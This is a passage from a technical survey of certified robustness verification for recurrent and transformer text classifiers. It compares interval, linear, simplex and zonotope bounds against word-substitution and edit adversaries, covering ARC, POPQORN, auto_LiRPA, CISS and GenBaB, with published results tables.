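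Jia and colleagues used artificial sequences of 3 to 10 words to test whether an interval-trained LSTM can retain information for long, which the other two tasks don't show. The label depended on whether the first and last words matched, and the adversary could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM with 300 hidden units reached 100 per cent certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

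Intervals usually widen at every time step, but an LSTM could limit this by solving the task with gates that are almost fully open or closed. Units that store the first word need forget gates near 1 and input gates near 0, so later words add hardly any width. Units that hold the current word need forget gates near 0, which remove the width left by earlier words. Jia and colleagues had to train for 50 passes on the ordinary loss before introducing the bounds, because the network otherwise got stuck in poor solutions.

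### A limit on the number of changes

Replacing every word in a review is an extreme attack. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the adversary to $\delta$ substitutions, which replace either words with synonyms or characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. A box containing all the allowed texts would not enforce this limit, because it also contains the texts in which every symbol has changed.

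They use a simplex instead, the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points. Let $x_0$ be the vector for the whole original text, and let $d_1, \dots, d_M$ be the displacements that the $M$ possible single substitutions cause. The corners are $x_0$ and the points $x_0 + \delta d_i$. A text with $k \leq \delta$ substitutions at different positions lies inside because

$$x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i = \left(1 - \frac{k}{\delta}\right)x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\delta}\left(x_0 + \delta d_i\right),$$

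where we have numbered the chosen substitutions from 1 to $k$. The weights on the right are non-negative and sum to 1. To bound a neuron in the first layer, the verifier evaluates it at every corner and takes the smallest and largest values. From the second layer onwards it uses ordinary intervals.

Suppose a neuron adds up contributions from 20 words. Replacing one of the words can raise the sum by 1, and replacing any other can raise it by 0.2. With at most $\delta = 3$ substitutions, the true maximum increase is 1.4. The simplex gives 3, because it triples the largest single effect, and the box gives 4.8. The simplex is not always tighter, though. If the neuron added up only five of these words, including the influential one, the box would give 1.8 and the simplex still 3. The limit on substitutions also disappears after the first layer, because each neuron's interval may be based on a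 different set of three changes.

Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks, with one convolutional layer followed by one to three linear layers, and did not test an LSTM or an attention model. Their experiments have an advantage over those of Jia and colleagues, because with a small $\delta$ they could try every permitted text and measure robust accuracy exactly. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts (clean accuracy), accuracy under an attack called HotFlip, and exact robust accuracy. SST contains short film-review sentences, and AG News contains news items in four categories.

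| Task | Normal training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, $\delta=3$ | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3% | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7% | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8% | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1% |
| SST words, $\delta=3$ | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8% | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6% | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6% | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5% |
| AG News characters, $\delta=2$ | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1% | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0% | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6% | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1% |

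Adversarial training adds HotFlip's successful texts to the training data. On SST characters, exhaustive search cuts the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 74.9 to 25.8 per cent, because HotFlip misses many harmful typos. The same search leaves the interval-trained network at 73.1 per cent, although adversarial training looks best under HotFlip alone. Exhaustive search could require up to 1,436,026 evaluations of the network for one sentence, while the interval certificate takes the equivalent of two.

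With words, the adversary has far fewer texts to choose from, at most 5,136 per sentence, and interval training improves on adversarial training by only 1.9 points. Many of these networks also resist attacks that intervals cannot rule out. Huang and colleagues suspected that the word vectors, which stayed fixed during training, placed synonyms too far apart. When they switched to vectors that place synonyms closer together, they could verify up to 33.2 per cent more examples with intervals. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding that interval training needs a way to reshape the word vectors.

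### Edits that change the length

Deleting a word moves every later word to an earlier time step, so one box per position no longer describes the possible texts. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, handle such edits with a method called ARC. The user writes each edit as a rule that matches a short string and gives its replacements, and limits how often the rule may apply. The rule language comes from their 2020 paper, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*.

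Many of the edited texts begin with the same words, and an LSTM is in the same state after reading the same beginning. ARC therefore computes each shared state once. Suppose the adversary may delete some stop words, such as "to" and "the", and replace some words with synonyms. Let $B_{j,d,s}$ be a box that contains every hidden and cell state the LSTM can reach after the first $j$ original words with exactly $d$ deletions and $s$ substitutions. The box follows from earlier ones:

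$$B_{j,d,s} = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_j,\, B_{j-1,d,s}) \;\sqcup\; B_{j-1,d-1,s} \;\sqcup\; \mathrm{LSTM}(S_j,\, B_{j-1,d,s-1}).$$

The first term keeps word $j$, the second deletes it, and the third replaces it with a word from the box $S_j$ around its synonyms. A term drops out if the rule does not match or if its count would be negative. The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the smallest box that contains the boxes on either side of it.

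If a text begins "to the movie" and one of the first two words is deleted, the LSTM has read either "to" or "the" before it reaches "movie". ARC encloses the two resulting states in one box, so it needs only one further evaluation for "movie". With up to two deletions and two substitutions, ARC keeps at most nine boxes per word, and the total computation grows linearly with the length of the text.

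Merging boxes loosens the bounds further. For example, the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 12 merge into one from 1 to 12, most of which neither text can reach. But ARC keeps a separate box for each number of edits, so the edit limit still applies at the last time step, whereas with the simplex it is lost after the first layer. With up to three synonym substitutions on SST, Zhang and colleagues report 73.3 per cent certified accuracy for their LSTM and quote 44.5 per cent for Huang and colleagues' convolutional network. The exact robust accuracies are close, at 77.9 and 76.5 per cent. The gap in certified accuracy must therefore come almost entirely from the tightness of the bounds, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

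For an LSTM on SST, with up to two edits of each kind, the results were:

| Permitted edits | Training | Clean | Certified | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | Normal | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| Deletions and synonyms | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplications and synonyms | Normal | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| Duplications and synonyms | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
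| Deletions and duplications | Normal | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| Deletions and duplications | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

In the first pair of rows, certified accuracy rises by 68 points but exact robust accuracy rises by only 8, so most of the improvement is in how much robustness the intervals can prove. On the IMDB reviews, where an adversary could change every listed word, most of the rise in certified accuracy had to come from a real gain in robustness.

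The bounds also loosen as the adversary is allowed more edits. Zhang and colleagues tested the LSTM trained for two duplications and two substitutions with different limits on each. At limits of one, two and three, certified accuracy was 3.6, 8.6 and 12.4 points below exact robust accuracy. At five of each, where a sentence can have about $10^{10}$ variants, ARC still certified 41.7 per cent of the test set.

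ARC also covers bidirectional LSTMs and tree-shaped ones, which combine words along a sentence's grammatical structure. The tree-shaped networks sort sentences into five classes and have lower accuracy throughout. For deletions and synonym substitutions, ARC training raised their certified accuracy from 4.1 to 30.9 per cent and their exact robust accuracy from 33.8 to 41.9 per cent.

### Training with tighter bounds

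Interval bounds can certify more sentences than linear bounds when the network has been trained with them. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC, which uses intervals, with POPQORN, which uses linear bounds, on 100 sentences with up to three synonym substitutions. On a normally trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 28 per cent of the sentences and ARC 5 per cent, but on an ARC-trained LSTM, ARC certified 67 per cent and POPQORN 22 per cent. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN 12.7 minutes, about 4,500 times as long.

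The comparison put POPQORN at a disadvantage. POPQORN accepts only norm balls, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a ball large enough to contain the most distant synonym. That ball includes many points that the word list does not require. POPQORN also crashed on 45 per cent of the sentences for the ARC-trained network. On the normal network, it did better than intervals despite the larger input set.

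If tight bounds help on ordinary networks, they might also help during training. Du and colleagues tested this by computing the worst-case loss with Cert-RNN instead of plain intervals. The networks were vanilla ones with 32 units, and the table gives their average certified radii on 500 test examples, with clean accuracy in brackets for the two robust methods:

| Task | Normal training | Interval training | Cert-RNN training |
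|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0207 | 0.0219 (80%) | 0.0224 (79%) |
| Toxic comments | 0.0332 | 0.0428 (91%) | 0.0436 (90%) |
| Web addresses | 0.0361 | 0.0702 (92%) | 0.0730 (91%) |

Cert-RNN training enlarges the radius by 2 to 4 per cent over interval training but lowers clean accuracy by one point on each task. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer approximation of tanh. The gain is probably small because interval training has already removed most of the looseness that a better method could avoid.

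The gain may also be within the noise. In another experiment on toxic comments, Du and colleagues give a radius of 0.0205 for the normally trained network and 0.0416 for the interval-trained one, where the table has 0.0332 and 0.0428. Both discrepancies are larger than the 0.0008 difference between the two training methods. The networks contain no gate products, so it remains open whether joint planes would help train an LSTM.

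### The cost in clean accuracy

Interval training lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. For Jia and colleagues' convolutional network, accuracy fell from 89 to 81 per cent on IMDB, and for their bag-of-words network it fell from 83 to 79 per cent on SNLI. They do not report this figure for their LSTM, but Zhang and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM with the same method and measured 76.8 per cent on IMDB. Zhang and colleagues compared this network with one trained with ARC and one trained with the defence from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), which searches for the worst mixture of permitted word vectors and offers no certificate. In the last two columns, the adversary may make up to two substitutions.

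| Training | Clean | Certified | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, any number of substitutions | 76.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Uncertified defence, any number of substitutions | 82.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC, up to two substitutions | 86.3% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the strength of the adversary. ARC trains its network against only two substitutions and keeps 9.5 points more clean accuracy than Jia and colleagues' method. But its certificates cover at most two substitutions, while those from Jia and colleagues' method cover changes to every word at once.

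The rest seems to come from the intervals themselves. The uncertified defence also trains for any number of substitutions, yet it has 6 points more clean accuracy and 12.5 points more exact robust accuracy than interval training. ARC's intervals cannot certify any of the uncertified defence's predictions, so a network can resist word substitutions well and still have bounds too loose to prove it. The exact figures cover only two substitutions, however, and the defence may do worse against more.

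Another sign of this restriction is that Jia and colleagues' interval-trained convolutional network reached only 86 per cent clean accuracy on its own training data, below the normally trained network's accuracy on unseen reviews. Making it wider or deeper did not help. They suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might, and they describe building a network with both state-of-the-art accuracy and provable robustness as an open problem. Intervals also get looser with depth, and a later attempt to certify BERT, a deep transformer, with intervals produced no usable result.

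*SAFER* (2020) uses random sampling instead of intervals. It classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of a text and derives a certificate from how often the predictions agree. On IMDB with up to two substitutions, Zhang and colleagues obtained 86.7 per cent certified accuracy with SAFER and 79.6 per cent with ARC on the same network. But SAFER's guarantee is statistical, with a 1 per cent significance level in this test, and it covers only substitutions. It can also reduce clean accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports that SAFER's accuracy fell from 96 to 82 per cent in exchange for some robustness.

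### What a word list leaves out

A certificate's value depends on whether the substitutions in its word list preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues publish randomly chosen texts from their attack, and some of the substitutions are poor. "Catch phrases" becomes "captures phrases", and "till" becomes "unless" where a viewer says they can't wait till a film comes out. In one favourable review, "incredible" becomes "unthinkable", which weakens the praise. If a replacement reverses the meaning, training still uses the original label, so the network learns to misclassify the altered text.

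Jia and colleagues defend the lists by citing Alzantot and colleagues, whose human judges found that texts altered in this way were similar to the originals and kept their labels. Using fixed lists and changing each word at most once also prevents the drift in meaning that repeated substitution allows. These arguments apply better to a few replacements than to a review in which every listed word changes. Jia and colleagues also deliberately leave out the language-model check during training, so that the network does not adapt to one particular language model. As a result, the network has to tolerate even replacements that do not fit the sentence.

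The lists are also too short in places. At least 24,389 of the 50,000 vocabulary words have no neighbours, so the adversary can never change them. A network can raise its certified accuracy by relying on such words, but this would not protect it against an attacker who uses different lists. Jia and colleagues recognised this danger for words outside the vocabulary and deleted them from every review before classification. They kept vocabulary words that have no neighbours, and they do not report how much the network depends on them.

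Real attackers can also misspell, insert, delete and rephrase. Jia and colleagues say intervals could in principle cover typos, and they leave insertions and deletions to future work. They consider robustness to a known set of changes necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. Huang and colleagues exclude paraphrases from their specification, but they expect substitutions to cover some other attacks and think the method could extend to added prefixes and suffixes.

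ARC partly addresses this objection because its rules can delete, duplicate or swap words and exchange whole phrases. One set of rules for film reviews lets "this is" become "it's" and allows an extra exclamation mark, and the ARC-trained LSTM reached 74.2 per cent certified accuracy under these rules. Someone still has to write each rule and set its limit, and a short list of patterns cannot cover free paraphrase. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) considers an adversary limited by edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements of single symbols. This limit does not require a list of synonyms, but a single edit can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning "now" into "not".

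## Which techniques carried over to attention

The recurrent verifiers appeared before the transformer verifiers and dealt with a similar product of two uncertain quantities, so they are precursors in a weak sense. Evidence that transformer verification took something from them could be a citation, shared code, or a formula that the two groups are unlikely to have taken from the same older source. Many of the resemblances are not evidence of this kind, because POPQORN and the first transformer verifier both extend CROWN, and the resemblances could have come from there.

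### The products in an attention layer

A transformer processes all the positions of a sequence in parallel. In a self-attention layer, each position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, all of them linear functions of the previous layer's output at that position. The layer compares each query with every key, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

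$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The middle formula is the softmax. If the adversary can change the input, all the quantities on the right-hand sides may vary, so a verifier has to bound two kinds of multiplication and a division.

Multiplying a weight by a value closely resembles a gate product. With only two positions, the first weight is $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$ and the output is

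$$v_2 + \sigma(s_1 - s_2)\,(v_1 - v_2),$$

which contains a product of the form $\sigma(v)\,z$, the same form as an LSTM's forget product. POPQORN's and Prover's planes would apply to it directly. With more positions, each weight depends on all the scores, and a plane in two variables no longer covers the whole operation.

Multiplying a query by a key is different because neither factor passes through a sigmoid or tanh first. In the product $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, the two factors' ranges have half-widths of at most 0.5 and 1, so the multiplication error $\delta_a\delta_k$ never exceeds 0.5. The ranges of queries and keys have no such fixed limits, and each score sums many of their products.

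Suppose a query and a key have 64 coordinates, each known to within $\pm 0.1$. The upper and lower planes for one product are 0.02 apart at the centre of the rectangle, so the gap for the score, which sums 64 products, is 1.28. A standard transformer divides the score by 8, the square root of 64, which reduces the gap to 0.16. If the coordinates are known only to within $\pm 0.3$, the scaled gap is nine times as large, at 1.44. After the exponential, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 4.

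### From fitted planes to a formula

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe their verifier in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* as the first for transformers. Their abstract lists "cross-nonlinearity", the multiplication or division of two perturbed quantities, among the challenges that previous work had not discussed. That is an overstatement, since Ko and colleagues had bounded gate products in POPQORN a year earlier. Shi, Zhang and colleagues correct it in their introduction, where they cite POPQORN's use of gradient descent to find bounding planes and reject it as too inefficient for self-attention.

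The number of products supports this objection. The main models have 4 attention heads and a hidden size of 256, or 64 coordinates per head if the heads share them equally. For a sentence with 32 positions, each layer then needs 262,144 multiplications to compute the scores and as many to weight the values. An LSTM with 256 units needs 24,576 gate products to read the same sentence. POPQORN's method searches for an upper and a lower plane for each multiplication, so it would require more than a million searches per transformer layer at every trial radius.

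Shi and colleagues replace the search with a formula. For $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, they use

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\leq\; xy \;\leq\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

The planes that bound $xy$ are two of McCormick's four inequalities, although the paper derives them from scratch by minimizing the volume between a valid plane and the surface. The difference between $xy$ and a plane is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed, and linear in $y$ when $x$ is fixed, so a plane that is valid at the four corners of the rectangle is valid throughout it, and no search is necessary. The surface $\sigma(v)\,z$, however, curves along two edges of its rectangle, so a verifier also has to check points between the corners.

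The proof finds two lower planes with the same volume and uses the first, and it does the same for the upper planes. This choice is arbitrary because, as with gate products, the volume does not determine which plane gives the better final bound. Prover also minimises this volume, but both papers date from 2020, so the shared criterion is weak evidence of borrowing in either direction.

Other links to the recurrent work are easier to document. Shi and colleagues call the elements of the input sequence "frames", as POPQORN does, and give each perturbed frame its own norm ball. Their final bound, like POPQORN's, has one norm term for each perturbed frame. They also cite Ko and colleagues for the assumption that an unnoticeable attack changes few positions, which their method relies on to save computation. However, they say only that their steps resemble CROWN, and they could easily have extended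 CROWN's formula to sum over separate balls independently of POPQORN.

The author lists are consistent with two branches of work after CROWN. Weng and Daniel went on to co-write POPQORN, while two of their CROWN co-authors, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, went on to co-write the transformer verification paper. The two later papers share no authors.

### Softmax and layer normalisation

None of the recurrent verifiers had to bound a softmax inside the network. Shi and colleagues break it into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication. The exponential is convex, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. The tangent has to stay positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound. A tangent at $d$ stays positive over the whole range if $d < l + 1$, where $l$ is the lowest possible score. They therefore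 use the midpoint of the range or a point just below $l + 1$, whichever is smaller.

This approach bounds each operation separately, as Cert-RNN-Pre does, and has the same weakness. The exponential of a score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its weight, and bounding the two separately loses part of the dependence between them. The table shows the resulting bounds on the first weight for two positions whose scores vary independently. The bounds in the last column come from treating the weight as a single sigmoid of the score difference and enclosing it between lines parallel to its chord.

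| Range of each score | True weight | Intervals, numerator and denominator separate | Linear rules of the 2020 verifier | One sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm 0.1$ | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.409 to 0.611 | 0.448 to 0.569 | 0.450 to 0.550 |
| $\pm 0.5$ | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.184 to 1.359 | 0.221 to 1.497 | 0.262 to 0.738 |

The linear rules give much tighter bounds than intervals for narrow ranges, but a higher upper bound for the wider ones. For those, both methods allow a weight above 1, which softmax cannot produce. The linear bounds still include the weight's dependence on the input, so they may be tighter once later operations cancel part of that dependence.

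Layer normalisation caused even more trouble. This operation, which a standard transformer applies at several points, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is zero whenever its input's range crosses zero. If this happens to many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small, which makes the upper bound on the quotient very large.

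Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division by the standard deviation from their networks. On one-layer models for Yelp reviews, accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.7 per cent with standard normalisation to 91.5. The average certified radius in the Euclidean norm rose from 0.13 to 48 per cent of the upper bound. So the results below are for transformers that the researchers altered to make them easier to verify.

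### Every position depends on every other

Each state in an unrolled LSTM depends directly on the previous state and the current frame, whereas each output position in self-attention depends directly on all $n$ positions. A fully backward calculation through $m$ sub-layers therefore needs a coefficient matrix for every pair of positions and every pair of sub-layers, or $O(m^2n^2)$ matrices in total.

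Carrying linear bounds forwards takes less computation because the verifier writes each neuron's bounds directly as linear functions of the perturbed words, so it needs only $O(mn)$ matrices. It treats words that the adversary cannot change as constants. The reduction depends on the assumption, shared with POPQORN, that few words are perturbed.

Forward bounds are usually looser, however, because the verifier fixes bounds on each neuron before accounting for how later layers combine the neurons. At a layer with weights $W$, it multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values $|W|$, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. A backward pass multiplies by $W$ itself, which allows some cancellation, as it did for the two occurrences of $h_1$ in the two-step recurrent example.

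Shi and colleagues combine the two directions. They carry bounds forwards through each attention layer and backwards through the other sub-layers. When a backward pass reaches the nearest attention layer, the verifier inserts that layer's forward bounds, which are already in terms of the input words, and stops. This reduces the number of matrices to $O(m^2n)$. The comparison below uses smaller models with one perturbed position, and gives the average certified radius in the Euclidean norm and the computation time in seconds:

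| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combined method gives almost the same radii as the fully backward one in less than a fifth of the time. Like POPQORN, it propagates bounds backward, but only between attention layers, so it applies POPQORN's defining recursion over shorter stretches of the network.

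### How the bounds behave with depth

The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch. Shi and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because current techniques could not verify them tightly. They averaged the results over ten correctly classified test sentences and compared their radii with those from plain intervals. For the upper bound, they tried every word in the vocabulary at the perturbed position and measured the distance to the closest one that changed the prediction. The table gives averages in the Euclidean norm:

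| Data | Layers | Interval radius | Linear radius | Upper bound | Linear ÷ upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

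Each additional layer shrinks the radius certified with interval bounds by a factor of 300 to 1,400. The radius certified with linear bounds shrinks much more slowly, but it still shrinks while the upper bound hardly changes, much as POPQORN's radius did over longer sequences. In a transformer, the looseness accumulates over layers instead of time steps. Part of the gap may not be due to the verifier, because the upper bound is computed only from actual words, and a vector that represents no word could change the prediction at a smaller distance from the input.

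POPQORN introduced the ranking of words by their certified radii, which works better in transformers because they have no time steps. LSTM verifiers tend to give early words smaller radii, but this effect should largely disappear in a transformer because every position passes through the same number of layers.

Shi and colleagues also tested the ranking against sentiment labels. SST rates each word's sentiment from 0 to 4, and they measured a word's importance by its distance from the neutral rating of 2. Over 100 sentences, the words with the smallest radii relative to the length of their vectors had an average importance of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients. The words ranked least important averaged 0.01 when ranked by radius and 0.40 when ranked by gradient. This is better evidence than the selected examples in the recurrent studies, although it comes from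 a one-layer model.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still looks for the certified radius used in the recurrent papers, which is the largest perturbation at which the prediction provably stays unchanged. It considers encoders of the kind used in BERT for classification, but not decoders, which generate text.

### One program for both architectures

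POPQORN and the transformer verifier each came with code for a single type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) replaced such code with auto_LiRPA, a library that derives linear bounds for any network written as a graph of operations. The paper cites both verifiers as extensions of CROWN and describes its framework as a superset of them. This is documented reuse, but it also supports the view that the two verifiers are parallel branches, since the paper does not present either as an extension of the other.

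The library needs one bounding rule for each basic operation. It starts at the output with a coefficient of 1 and works backwards. At each operation, it passes coefficients to the inputs and adds them to any already there from other routes. It processes an operation only after processing every later operation that uses the result.

The LSTM recursion already added together the two coefficients of the cell state. In a transformer, the same procedure adds the contributions from all the positions that attend to a word. An unrolled LSTM is also a graph, so recursion through time is no longer a separate technique.

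Xu and colleagues divide most network operations into linear functions, nonlinear functions of one variable, and nonlinear functions of two variables, which include multiplication. Their framework therefore splits a gate product into a sigmoid, sometimes a tanh, and a multiplication. It could accept a joint rule for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ as a function of two variables, but the published list of rules does not include one. So although the framework covers all the networks that POPQORN does, and more, it does not necessarily reproduce POPQORN's bounds.

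Xu and colleagues credit the transformer paper as the first to discuss relaxing multiplication. Ko and colleagues had already relaxed products containing a sigmoid, and Jia and colleagues had given an interval rule for products in general. But the widely applicable multiplication rule in the shared library uses the planes derived for attention.

The library also changes how a verifier treats word substitution sets. Instead of enclosing the permitted texts in a box or a simplex at the start, it can wait until the end, when the score's linear bound is a sum with one term per word. Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th word, $e(w_i)$ its vector and $a_i$ its coefficients in the lower bound. If $g_{i,j}$ is the smallest value after the first $i$ words with $j$ of them replaced, then

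$$g_{i,j} = \min\left\{\, g_{i-1,j} + a_i \cdot e(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w' \in S(x,i)} a_i \cdot e(w') \right\}.$$

The first option keeps word $i$, and the second replaces it with the worst permitted word. For the earlier neuron that sums contributions from 20 words, taking maxima instead of minima in this recursion gives the true maximum increase of 1.4, which both the simplex and the box overestimated. The recursion enforces the limit exactly for the linear bound, but the ranges inside the network may still come from a looser method.

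Xu and colleagues tested an LSTM and a transformer on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, with up to six substitutions per sentence. They also used six substitutions when training the robustly trained networks in the table, whose figures are averages over five runs. "Intervals plus backward" means that intervals give the ranges inside the network and a backward pass gives the final bound.

| Network | Training | Bounds | Clean | Certified, 1 substitution | Certified, 6 substitutions |
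|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Normal | Intervals | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | Normal | Forward plus backward | 84.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer | Normal | Intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer | Normal | Forward plus backward | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| LSTM | Robust | Intervals | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Transformer | Robust | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| LSTM | Robust | Intervals plus backward | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
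| Transformer | Robust | Intervals plus backward | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

On the normally trained networks, linear bounds certified many of the transformer's predictions and none of the LSTM's. Attention was easier to verify than the LSTM here, despite its softmax and many products. The LSTM's depth probably explains part of the difference, because errors in its bounds pass through a step for every word in the sentence.

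The missing joint planes may explain another part. In the ARC experiments, POPQORN did certify some sentences on a normally trained LSTM. The two results come from different networks with different word lists, so they are only a hint. A direct test would be to run auto_LiRPA on the same LSTM with and without a joint rule for its gate products.

### Why interval training stopped at BERT

The robust rows of the table show that interval training carried over to a transformer. The transformer's certified accuracy was 76.6 per cent, close to the LSTM's 76.2, and the LSTM's results varied by more than a point between runs. Adding a backward pass raised the transformer's certified accuracy by 0.8 points.

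Jia and colleagues' interval method did not carry over to BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* compares certified accuracy on IMDB and Yelp reviews when the adversary may make any number of substitutions. With a shallow convolutional network, the interval method reached 68.60 per cent on IMDB and 83.81 per cent on Yelp. With BERT, the paper lists its results as "N.A." on both datasets, explaining that the intervals grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use.

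The paper concludes more broadly that interval training does not suit transformers. The SST-2 results are evidence against this, since they come from an interval-trained transformer. Depth is a more likely obstacle than attention itself. If each of the standard BERT model's 12 layers after the first divided the interval radius by 300, the smallest factor in the 2020 measurements, the radius would fall from about $10^{-4}$ to about $10^{-31}$, far below the precision of the arithmetic. Interval training can tighten the bounds considerably, and those measurements are for networks trained without it, so the calculation indicates only how much a training method would have to overcome.

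The 2022 method CISS uses intervals in a smaller role, to bound a shallow convolutional encoder placed in front of BERT. The bounds limit how far any permitted substitution can move the encoder's output. CISS adds random noise to that output, and BERT classifies many noisy copies. The level of agreement among these classifications gives a radius within which the majority vote should not change. If this radius is at least as large as the interval limit, the prediction is certified.

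CISS reached 76.45 per cent certified accuracy on IMDB and 90.58 per cent on Yelp. The guarantee is statistical, with at least 99.9 per cent confidence for each example, because it relies on a finite number of noisy copies. The method uses exact reasoning where the network is shallow and sampling where it is deep, so it never has to bound an attention layer.

### Zonotopes in attention layers

Zonotopes have a similar history. DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, uses them to verify transformers. It is unlikely to have taken the idea from Cert-RNN, a verifier for recurrent networks, because that appeared in the same year. DeepZ had already supplied the general method for feed-forward networks.

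A product of two zonotope variables shows how much the two settings share. If $q = q_0 + \sum_i q_i e_i$ and $k = k_0 + \sum_i k_i e_i$ have the same error terms, then

$$qk = q_0k_0 + \sum_i (q_0k_i + k_0q_i)\,e_i + \sum_i\sum_j q_ik_j\,e_ie_j.$$

The first two parts are already in zonotope form, and the double sum lies within $\pm\left(\sum_i |q_i|\right)\left(\sum_j |k_j|\right)$. This is the centred form of Cert-RNN-Pre, with the same linear part and the same error $\delta_a\delta_k$. It follows from multiplying out the brackets, so its presence in both places would not prove that one took it from the other.

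A verifier can compute tighter bounds by using the shared error terms, because the square $e_i^2$ lies between 0 and 1. If $q$ and $k$ both equal $e_1$, for example, the centred form bounds their product by $\pm 1$, while the squared term gives the exact range from 0 to 1. In attention, queries and keys often depend on the same perturbed words. Cert-RNN discards this dependence when it encloses the possible pairs in a rectangle, and its joint rules for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ do not apply to a product of queries and keys.

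Bounds from richer sets still loosen quickly with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a type of zonotope on a synthetic four-layer transformer, using five samples. With layer-by-layer propagation and a perturbation of 0.005, one certified share falls to 12.5 per cent at layer 2 and zero at layer 3. With a perturbation of 0.01, it is zero at both layers.

The paper recovers the lost certificates by replacing all earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the unperturbed input. But it estimates the approximation's error from 30 perturbed points. Without a correction like Prover's shift, these points could miss the largest error, and the recovered certificates would not be proofs.

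### Splitting and shared pipelines

The clearest example of a shared technique is GenBaB, a verifier that handles multiplications in LSTMs and transformers the same way. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which uses branch and bound when auto_LiRPA's bounds fail to prove a property. The paper's experiments include LSTMs and vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image.

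Splitting reduces the error for a product in the same way in any network, including when attention multiplies a query coordinate by a key coordinate. The multiplication error is $\delta_a\delta_k$, so halving the range of one factor halves the error. In the running LSTM example, splitting the sigmoid's range of [0.269, 0.731] at its midpoint reduces the error from 0.176 to 0.088 on each side.

GenBaB splits the input to a nonlinear operation instead of the operation itself, because several operations may share that input. An LSTM's cell state feeds both the tanh of the current step and the forget product of the next, so one split can tighten both. For each type of operation, GenBaB computes good split points in advance for many possible input ranges and stores them in a table. Like Lin and Hong's later rule, it minimizes the total area between the bounds, or the volume if the operation has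 two inputs.

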